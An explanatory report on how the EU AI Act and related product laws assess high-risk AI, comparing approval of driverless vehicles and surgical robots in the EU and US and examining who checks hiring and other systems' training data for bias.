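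They also object to how the AI Act uses product law to decide which AI is high-risk. Legislators mostly decided which products need an outside check before anyone expected those products to contain AI. Adding AI can make a product more dangerous, but if its product law requires no third-party assessment, the AI Act does not treat the AI as high-risk. The amendment keeps this method and tells the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some AI requirements can be limited for those products. This could remove duplicate work, but the result will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

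### Machinery gets its own regime

The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the list of product laws that Article 43 refers to, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on data, accuracy, oversight, quality management and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own.

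This change makes the machinery entries in the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues out of date, but one of their findings is still useful. The machinery regulation requires third-party assessment for machine-learning components that ensure safety and whose behaviour evolves. The maker can choose a procedure in which the design is examined and the maker then declares its own production compliant. This procedure doesn't require an audit of the quality management system. The amendment tells the Commission to carry over the AI Act's quality management requirements, but not Annex VII. The lack of a mandatory audit, which lawmakers fixed for boilers and lifts, could therefore remain for industrial robots, depending on how the Commission writes the new rules.

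### When the rules apply, and to which systems

The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including biometrics and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect yet because lawmakers postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. They blamed delays in setting up national authorities and in finishing the standards.

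Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, including copies sold after that date. If the stadium company lawfully sells one copy of its face-recognition system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. That gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make them more accurate or less biased. The exemption may not last long for most software, since few companies can go years without making significant changes.

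Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. AI components of certain large EU information systems have until the end of 2030.

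## Who approves self-driving vehicles and surgical robots?

In the EU, a national authority must approve a self-driving vehicle before it goes on sale, and a notified body must certify most surgical robots. Neither product goes through the AI Act's Annex VII procedure. Vehicles have a separate approval system that the AI Act barely affects. Surgical robots follow medical device law, and from August 2028 those with high-risk AI will also undergo most of the Annex VII checks.

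### How the EU approves a driverless shuttle

Europe regulates cars by type approval. An authority examines a design, and once it approves the design, the manufacturer may sell vehicles that match it. Each member state has an approval authority, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands, and an approval from one is normally valid in all of them. The authority can delegate the testing and auditing to a technical service, often a commercial company such as a German TÜV, but it makes the final decision. The manufacturer pays and can choose where to apply, so it may still be able to look for a lenient assessor.

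The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles that operate within a defined area, along a fixed route or in a car park. Cars that a driver must keep supervising fall under separate rules for driver assistance. Member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on one such system, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

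Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital. It must give the authority a safety file that states where, when and in what weather the shuttle can operate. In the file, the company also describes the sensors and software, analyses what could go wrong, and reports its own tests. It can keep its most confidential analyses on its premises, but must let the assessors read them there. The assessors spot-check whether the safety argument is logical and whether the company has built what the file describes.

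The authority or its technical service also audits the company's safety management system, much as a notified body audits a quality management system. A company that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle's approval is at risk.

The assessors then conduct or witness tests on a track and on real roads, choosing the speeds, obstacles and bends. The shuttle must stop for a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, and it must not brake hard for a manhole cover. The assessors also simulate faults in individual components to see whether the shuttle comes to a safe stop. The company can use computer simulations as further evidence, but not as a replacement for the physical tests.

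Once the shuttles are in service, the company must immediately notify the authorities of any crash that injures someone badly enough to need medical help. It has one month to report certain other failures, such as driving outside the approved conditions. Each year it must show that the shuttles perform as safely as the original assessment suggested.

This examination is much more physical than the one Annex VII requires, because the assessor cannot approve the vehicle from documents alone. Still, tests can establish only a small part of what the authority needs to know. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. To be 95% confident of meeting that target from driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 shuttles running day and night more than two years. The authority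 therefore has to rely heavily on the company's safety argument and on reports after approval.

The figure of 1,500 is also the legal limit on how many vehicles of one type can be registered in the EU each year under its scheme for driverless vehicles. The European Commission (2025) planned to lift the limit for automated parking in 2025 and for other uses by 2026, but parking took longer than planned. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, added the safety tests that manufacturers needed to sell unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. A separate EU act brings those cars into ordinary whole-vehicle approval.

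### What the AI Act adds for vehicles

Jacobs and colleagues confirm that no conformity assessment under the AI Act currently applies to AI in vehicles. As in the 2021 proposal, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These include requirements on training data, so a future vehicle regulation could make approval authorities check that data. But the duty does not extend to the Act's assessment procedures, and "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

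The March 2026 amendment gives no sign of a new approach to data. Its recitals, where the Commission sets out its reasons, do not mention the AI Act. The new parking tests cover things like ramps, right of way and objects in the vehicle's path.

### The UN regulation

Governments agree common vehicle rules in a United Nations forum hosted by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records it as UN Regulation No. 185.

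The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the working party that drafted it gave the date as January 2027. The later date is more plausible because the treaty behind the regulation gives governments six months to object.

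The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including EU members, Japan and Britain, recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. For them, the vote starts a national process that may or may not end in binding rules.

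Under the new rules, the manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It does this mainly with a "safety case", which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

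This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance. But, as under Annex VII, two assessors could treat the same system differently, and the more lenient decision would then apply in other countries through mutual recognition. Shared guidance could reduce the problem, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules.

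Approval is also harder when a developer keeps retraining the software. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that an AI update not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. Someone has to decide which changes are significant, as with "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

### The American alternative

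In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The European Commission (2026) contrasts its own checks before sale with the self-certification used elsewhere.

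States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and their rules vary widely. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The department can suspend its permits. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.

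The American system lets companies deploy sooner, which produces evidence sooner. CTV News reports that private fleets of driverless taxis in the United States and China reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. In Europe, the limit of 1,500 registrations per type has restricted both the potential harm and what regulators can learn. If driverless cars prove safer than human drivers, as many of their developers expect, Europe's caution will also have led to some avoidable deaths. But under self-certification, other road users bear more of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

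### Does anyone check whether the car can see children?

The EU regulation does not specifically require anyone to examine the data used to train a vehicle's perception system. If the system keeps learning, the manufacturer must document how it processes data. The manufacturer must also record the origin and quality of the data used to validate its simulation tools. Neither duty would require anyone to check how many children appear in the training images. The assessors must be qualified in the car industry's main safety standards, but the regulation does not require expertise in machine learning.

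It does forbid the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics if a crash is unavoidable. However, a car could follow this rule and still endanger children more than adults because it detects them later.

The regulation's own braking formula shows how much a delay matters. For a vehicle with belted passengers that is closing on a pedestrian or cyclist, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

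*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term assumes braking at 6 m/s², and the others allow for starting to brake and for the brakes to build up force. At 60 km/h the formula gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. If the system recognises a child half a second late, the car travels another 8 metres before it starts to brake. On the same assumptions, it then hits the child at about 36 km/h.

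In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on 8,311 images from public driving data sets. They labelled the pedestrians by hand, with 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. Detection rates were 19.67 percentage points lower for children than for adults, and 7.52 points lower for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. The difference between men and women was only 1.1 points.

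A revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, put the gap for children at 20.14 points but no longer presented skin tone as a main finding. The result for children agrees with Brandao's earlier paper, *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (2019), which used a different set of images and found that all 24 detectors tested missed children more often than adults.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) also found lower accuracy for people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor obstructed views could explain the difference. But skin tone is hard to judge from a small, blurry figure in a street photograph, which is presumably why Li and colleagues had so few labels for it.

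None of these studies tested a commercial driverless car. The detectors worked from single camera images, whereas many driverless cars track pedestrians over time and also use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These extra sensors might close much of the gap, so the figures do not measure how often such cars would hit children, but they are a good reason for regulators to check.

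An audit of the training data would find part of the problem. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in widely used driving data sets and found that children and wheelchair users were extremely underrepresented. But children also occupy fewer pixels in an image because they are smaller, so adding more of them to the data might not be enough. A test with child-sized dummies would reveal a difference in performance whatever its cause.

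Authorities can already require such a test, since the regulation lets them vary the type of target and add scenarios. They can also take guidance from Euro NCAP, a consumer crash-testing programme that uses child dummies. But the regulation's minimum list of road tests specifies only a "pedestrian target", with no height given. For parking, it calls for special attention to children and prams, although the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system must detect. Dummies are much less useful for testing detection across skin tones, and an assessor would probably need a large, varied set of real images for that.

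### When a surgical robot contains AI

Many surgical robots make no decisions. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot reproduces their hand movements on a smaller scale while filtering out tremor. If engineers wrote fixed rules for doing this, the software is not AI under the AI Act and has no training data to inspect. The robot can still injure a patient if an arm sticks or an instrument breaks, but an assessor can check for these faults much as in other machines.

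Other software interprets the camera image. It might highlight the bile duct on the surgeon's screen, suggest where to cut, or place a stitch itself. If it learned from recordings of past operations, its mistakes may depend on which patients were recorded. A system trained mostly on slim patients, for example, might identify anatomy less reliably in obese ones.

Robots of this second kind are still uncommon in hospitals. *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots* (Lee et al., 2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It classed 86% at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the robot assists but the surgeon stays in control. Another 6% were at the third level, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, though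 manufacturers claimed in their marketing that more of them did.

Research is well ahead of clinical practice. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations of gallbladder surgery. In laboratory bench tests, it then clipped and cut the duct and artery in all eight pig organs without human help. This provides little evidence of safety in living patients, but a product based on this method would depend on its training data far more than today's robots do.

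### What a European notified body reviews

EU medical device law sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products, while a notified body must assess devices in the higher classes. A typical surgical robot is in class IIb, because it applies potentially hazardous energy to the body. Software that controls the robot belongs to the same class as the robot.

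Separate software that informs treatment is classified by the harm a bad decision could do. It is normally class IIa, but rises to IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that highlights the bile duct could therefore be in a higher class than the surgical robot used with it.

The company chooses and pays a notified body, as it would for other products. Jacobs and colleagues point out that medical devices do not use the standard EU modules, because their laws set their own procedures. Under the usual procedure, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and reviews technical documentation, including the clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as claimed. It reviews the documentation of every class III device, but for class IIb it may review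 a representative sample from each group of similar devices, with stricter rules for most implants. The notified body returns at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

The notified body can ask for more tests but is not required to operate the robot itself, so the EU tests driverless shuttles more directly than surgical robots. The surgical review's strength is its clinical evidence from patients. But when a robot relays a surgeon's movements, results depend partly on the surgeon's skill, so good results from an expert team may not carry over to a less experienced one.

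Medical device law does not mention training data, but a competent notified body would probably ask about it, because the law requires manufacturers to develop and validate software according to the state of the art. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, published a questionnaire in 2024 that covers how companies collect, label and manage data for AI. How thoroughly the data is examined still depends on the notified body.

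### One assessment under two laws

The AI Act will make examining data a clearer duty. In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, both made up of member state representatives, issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how companies should follow both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. The guidance isn't binding, and some of its dates are now wrong because it predates the 2026 amendment.

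The guidance recommends adding the AI Act's requirements to a company's existing quality management system and keeping a single set of technical documentation. The notified body can then assess both in one procedure. Adding AI to a device does not by itself move the device into a higher class.

The data requirements are the largest addition. The company must show that its training, validation and test data are relevant to the device's purpose and sufficiently representative of the patients it will be used on, and that it has checked the data for harmful bias. For the bile duct software, the notified body might ask how many recordings came from obese patients, children or people with scarring from earlier operations. It might also ask who marked the duct in each recording and how often the surgeons disagreed.

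Whether these duties apply to a robot may depend on how the company describes its AI. Under the 2026 amendment, AI built into a product is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, and the provider defines that purpose. The European Union gives "user assistance" as an example of a function that does not by itself make AI a safety component. A company might therefore describe software that highlights the bile duct as assistance for the surgeon. That argument should fail if a wrong highlight could lead the surgeon to cut the duct, because AI whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component. Software sold as a medical device in its own right does not raise this question, since it is the regulated product.

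The AI Act's requirements could still stop applying directly to surgical AI, as is already the case for cars. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers vehicles, so that the requirements would apply to them only through future medical device rules. The July 2026 amendment did not make that change.

### How the FDA reviews surgical robots

In the United States, staff at the FDA, a public agency, do most of the reviewing, and the manufacturer pays a fee. The manufacturer cannot take its application to a competing agency, so it has less opportunity than in Europe to look for a lenient assessor. The FDA still depends on fees for part of its budget and has to meet agreed targets for review speed.

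Lee and colleagues found that most surgical robots reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New types of device can use the De Novo procedure instead, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. Comparison with an older device works reasonably well for robots that relay a surgeon's movements, but it is less convincing for software that learned from data, since two programs with the same purpose can fail on different patients.

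The FDA asks about training data mostly through recommendations. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labelled the data and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends keeping test data separate from training data and reporting performance for relevant groups of patients. An FDA reviewer would normally see a description of the training data, not the data themselves. The FDA can also approve planned changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can retrain its software within set limits without a new application.

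Outsiders can see much less than the FDA does. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied, and 81.6% did not report their ages. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more detail in confidence, so these gaps don't show that reviewers ignored the question. But a hospital choosing between two products usually cannot tell from these documents whether either company tested its software on patients like the hospital's.

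### The approval paths side by side

| Product | Who inspects before use | Who pays | Evidence they see | Are training data examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Approval authority, often through a technical service | Manufacturer | Safety file, audit of safety management, track and road tests | No specific duty |
| Driverless vehicle, US | No federal approval; some states require permits | Manufacturer, for its own certification and any permits | Varies by state | No general federal duty |
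| Surgical robot without high-risk AI, EU | Notified body | Manufacturer | Technical documentation, clinical evidence, audit of quality management | None to examine if the software did not learn from data; otherwise it depends on the notified body |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI, EU, from August 2028 | Notified body | Manufacturer | The same, plus evidence on the AI Act's requirements | Yes, through documentation, with access to the data sets where necessary |
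| Surgical robot, US | FDA | Manufacturer through fees, with public funding for the agency | Usually a comparison with an existing device; stronger evidence for the riskiest | Usually through the manufacturer's description, if the software learned from data |

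## Who checks the training data for bias?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company that provides any high-risk system to examine the system's training, validation and test data for bias and to address any it finds. A notified body reviews some of that work for certain biometric systems and for most regulated products that contain high-risk AI. For software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams, the Act does not require anyone outside the company to examine the data before sale. Several authorities can examine it later if they have a reason to.

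The provider of the hiring program described earlier trains it on old applications from a pool of 10,000, of which 500 came from women. Each application includes a recruiter's decision, and some of the recruiters preferred men. The table shows who might discover this.

| Who | When | Access to the data | Duty to check them for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before sale | Full, except for data behind components it buys | Yes |
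| Notified body | Not at all, under current rules | None | None |
| Market surveillance authority | Usually after sale | Full, where its task requires it | Only if it investigates |
| Equality body | Usually after sale | Information and documents, through the market surveillance authority | None under the AI Act |
| Data protection authority | Whenever a company processes personal data | Personal data it needs for its tasks | Checks mainly that the processing is lawful |
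| Employer using the tool | During use | Its own applicants' data and the provider's instructions | Only for input data it controls |
| Auditor hired by the provider | Whenever the provider agrees | Whatever the contract and privacy law allow | Depends on the contract |

### The provider's duties

Article 10 requires the provider to have procedures covering where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, so the provider needs a lawful reason to reuse them for training software. Its procedures must also cover labelling, cleaning and other preparation, and its assumptions about what the data measure. The weak point here is the provider's assumption that the labels show who was suited to the job, when they actually record whom the recruiters chose.

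The data must also be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom employers will use the tool, and the data must reflect the place and setting of that use. A provider can meet these standards by combining data sets, for example by adding applications from a company that received more of them from women. The standards also apply to test data. A random test set of 1,500 applications from this pool would include only about 75 from women, a small sample for measuring how well the tool treats them.

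Under Article 10, the provider must look for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. It must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. If employers hire the men whom a hiring tool recommends, and the provider retrains the tool on those decisions, the new data will reproduce the recruiters' earlier preference for men.

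The Act does not define bias. According to van Bekkum's legal analysis, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025), the term could cover a calculation error, an unbalanced data set or an unbalanced group of users. Article 10 also does not list which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. Another legal analysis, *It's complicated* (2025), argues that appropriate measures must go beyond technical fixes. For the hiring tool, that might mean asking several managers to judge the old applications again without seeing the applicants' names.

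Companies sometimes catch these faults themselves. A 2018 Reuters report, which van Bekkum cites, described how Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that appeared to be biased against women. Amazon had trained it on CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men. But Amazon built the tool for its own use, so bad hires would have harmed its own business. A company that sells hiring software has more reason to accept a doubtful result.

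Checking is harder when a hiring tool contains a language model from another company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a compliance checklist for such tools. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the tool's provider, which is responsible for compliance, may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the developer will supply, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

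For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data. A provider that trains nothing itself might also argue that this rule applies to its system. It is unclear whether the argument would work, since somebody else trained the language model. If it did, Article 10 would not require anyone to check what the model had learned about men and women from its training data.

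### What the draft standards would add

European standards bodies are drafting two standards to turn Article 10 into working procedures. The first, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets. According to the German standards institute DIN, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct.

Its outline as of June 2025 appears in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport (2025), who leads the working group on data. It treats raw data separately from annotations, which for the hiring tool would mean separating the CVs from the recruiters' decisions. For each, it covers how to reduce bias and handle deliberately corrupted data. It also covers how to maintain and retire data sets, and how to keep test data independent. For example, if one person applied three times with slightly different CVs,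 a provider should presumably not train on two of them and test on the third.

The second draft, prEN 18283, is about bias. DIN says it covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the algorithm. The outline includes a process for assessing bias in data sets, measures of bias, and methods for reducing bias or limiting its effects. Davenport noted next to "measures of bias" that help was welcome.

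These standards could make self-assessment more thorough and easier for an authority to check later. But a metric doesn't set a threshold, so someone still has to decide how many women in the data are enough. The bias standard also covers bias that the provider and deployer define as "unwanted" in their own specification. If a hiring tool's specification never mentions disability, the provider might follow the procedure without testing for disability bias, although discrimination law would still apply. The final texts may differ from these outlines, because both standards were still confidential working drafts in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

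### What a notified body can do

No notified body examines hiring software today. The Commission can change this by moving hiring software to the third-party assessment procedure in Annex VII.

The notified body would start with the technical documentation, which must describe where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Under point 4.3 of Annex VII, the provider must also give the body full access, which can be remote, to the training, validation and test data sets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. But the body does not have to open the files. If the documentation reports that 500 applications came from women and describes the labels only as "recruiter decisions", an assessor who reads only the documentation could miss the recruiters' preference for men.

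A more curious assessor could ask the provider to compare the decisions on men and women with similar qualifications. If the provider's tests were unsatisfactory, the assessor would have to make the comparison itself.

If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment. The notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. The rule is demanding because a provider can often narrow a gap between groups with less work, for example by adjusting the system's scores. Under Annex VII, that does not remedy unsuitable training data. Retraining alone would not fix the hiring tool, because it would learn the same preference from the same labels. The provider would first have to correct or replace the labels.

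The rules on data access, testing and retraining also apply to high-risk AI in regulated products. A notified body could therefore force a company to retrain a surgical program if it found too few obese patients in the program's training recordings.

### Systems whose data no outsider examines before sale

Biometric systems are the only systems on the high-risk list that can currently require an outside assessment, according to the European Union's preamble to the amendment. The list's other uses include hiring, exams, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control, critical infrastructure, courts and elections. For all uses other than biometrics, the Act does not require an outside examination of the training data before sale, unless the software is also a regulated product that needs a notified body. Biometric systems and regulated products can also go without an outside examination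 if the law lets their makers rely on standards instead.

### What authorities can see afterwards

Suppose a rejected applicant complains about the hiring tool. The market surveillance authority can demand the training, validation and test data where its task requires them. It therefore has the legal power to look for the recruiters' preference in the data, but the data may have been deleted. The Act requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years but has no matching rule for data sets, and privacy law encourages companies to delete old applications. An authority that investigates in 2031 might have only the provider's description of the data.

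If the provider built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office would usually investigate instead. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office enter premises in the EU, copy data, appoint independent auditors to help, and order a company to preserve any data it has not already deleted.

Equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, are the most likely to recognise a pattern in applicants' complaints. Under the original Article 77, they and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could ask the provider directly for the documents it keeps under the Act. Under the amended article, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain them from the provider or employer "without undue delay". If the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool breaks the law, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a test.

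The change adds a step and makes equality bodies depend on the market surveillance authority's priorities. It may help equality bodies with few technical staff, because the authority now has to seek the information for them. Article 77 covers "information or documentation" and does not mention data sets, so an equality body might receive a description of the 10,000 applications but not the applications themselves.

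Equality bodies also keep their powers under other laws. In 2023, for example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze was allowed, and obliged, to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

Data protection authorities check whether the provider handled the applicants' personal data lawfully, and they can obtain the data they need to do so. An authority might find that the provider had no right to reuse the old applications, but it would be less likely to rule on whether 500 women are enough.

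### Employers and voluntary auditors

An employer that buys the hiring tool does not have to inspect its training data and has no right under the Act to see them. It receives instructions for use, which must, "when appropriate", describe the tool's performance for specific groups and give information about the data sets. The employer must monitor the tool and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

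This division of work leaves each company with only part of the information needed to check for bias. A provider in Greece may know its data well but not the Dutch labour market in which an employer uses the tool, and van Bekkum notes that the Act does not require the two to work together on bias. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past decisions might become a provider and take on the duties in Article 10, but it is unclear how much retraining this takes.

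The provider or the employer can also hire an auditor. Auditors can ask for anything, but they have no right to see the training data, and neither do journalists, researchers or campaign groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that outside audits are essential for holding AI companies to account, and that auditors need access to items such as the model and its training data. Because none of them has a right of access, a provider that suspects a problem can decline to hire an auditor.

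### Why a test for ethnic bias may need ethnic data

Suppose the provider also wants to know whether its tool disadvantages applicants of Moroccan origin. Even if the provider deletes every mention of ethnicity from the applications, a postcode, a school or a second language can act as a proxy for it. To find out whether they do, the provider needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants.

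Van Bekkum illustrates the problem with an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to pick out those who might be claiming too large a grant. None of these factors is ethnicity, but a combination of them might predict it. In the real case, the auditors had no data on ethnicity, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. That gave a first impression of whether the system was biased, but it could not show how the system treated particular ethnic groups.

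The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, disability, religion or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the provider can test for bias against women under ordinary privacy rules. People can consent to the use of sensitive data, but consent is valid only if they give it freely, and a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

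Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary, if it meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
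- Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents their access.
- The data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The exception was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The extension helps companies like Breeze. Dating apps are not high-risk, so Breeze had no such exception to rely on, even after the Institute told it to remove the discrimination. Article 4a already applies, so providers can start testing for bias before their other duties begin.

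The newly included companies still need a general legal ground under the GDPR for processing personal data. Van Bekkum thinks the best one for providers is their legal obligation to look for bias. Article 4a states that it creates no such obligation for deployers, so an employer may have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which gives applicants a right to object. If many object, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

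Even when the use of data on ethnicity is permitted, the data may be missing. Most CVs do not state ethnicity, so someone has to ask applicants or infer it. Ethnic categories also differ between countries, and experts disagree about whether people should classify themselves.

### Is an outside auditor one of the "other parties"?

The ban on access by other parties makes sense as a privacy rule, because each extra copy of the applicants' ethnicity data increases the risk of a leak. The ban was added to the Act during negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft required only "appropriate" safeguards, and the European Parliament's compromise text of May 2023 added a ban on sending the data to third parties, according to conference slides published by CNIL (2023), the French data protection authority. The 2026 amendment repeated the condition almost word for word and did not define "other parties".

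Punzi and colleagues read the rule strictly. Their checklist includes auditors among the third parties that a provider should keep away from the sensitive data. The wording supports this reading, since it covers any access and makes no exception for auditors.

There is also a case for a looser reading. The Act's preamble allows providers to use outside firms that offer certified compliance services, including checks of data governance and data set integrity. Article 4a lets "authorised persons" see the data and does not require them to be employees. Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles data only on a company's instructions is not a "third party", so an auditor on such a contract might not be an "other party" either. However, the AI Act's wording differs from the GDPR's, and its preamble is not binding.

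Van Bekkum takes an intermediate position but does not discuss hired auditors directly. On this reading, a provider may not pass the sensitive data to employers or build a platform for sharing them, but it can probably receive anonymised data from an organisation that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

The strict reading seems wrong for notified bodies and market surveillance authorities. The Act specifically gives them full access to the data sets where they need it, and it would make little sense for another article to take that access away. The preamble also names notified bodies among those who should be able to use high-quality data sets.

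The question is open for voluntary auditors. The looser reading seems slightly better to the extent that the auditor works under the provider's control. But on that reading, the auditor with the strongest legal claim to see the data is the one who acts only on the provider's instructions, which is hard to reconcile with independence.

Uncertainty alone may lead providers to refuse auditors access to sensitive data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises the Act for leaving providers to interpret these conditions without guidance, when mistakes can lead to large fines. A provider can avoid that risk by refusing access. The standards will not help much either. In 2025 Davenport reported that the working group was not standardising the exception, partly because it did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

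### Ways around the problem

The most promising workaround is for the auditor to write the test and the provider to run it on its own computers, returning only totals. These might show, for example, that the tool shortlisted 40 of 400 applicants of Moroccan origin (10%) and 800 of 4,000 others (20%). The auditor learns about the gap without seeing anyone's ethnicity. The Act's preamble mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data as a way to protect privacy.

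The auditor then has to trust that the provider ran the right test on the right data. It can rely less on trust by supervising the run or adding invented records for which it already knows the correct result. Totals for very small groups can also reveal individuals, so the provider may have to withhold them, even though these groups often most need checking. Inviting the auditor to the provider's office would not solve the legal problem, because Article 4a bans access as well as transfer.

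A statistics office or another trusted organisation could instead hold the data on ethnicity and supply anonymised results. This would suit a public agency whose records the office can already match, but a private company's job applicants would be harder to match. Someone must also have collected the data lawfully. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the original exception gave data brokers no right to gather sensitive data for providers, and Article 4a does not give them that right either.

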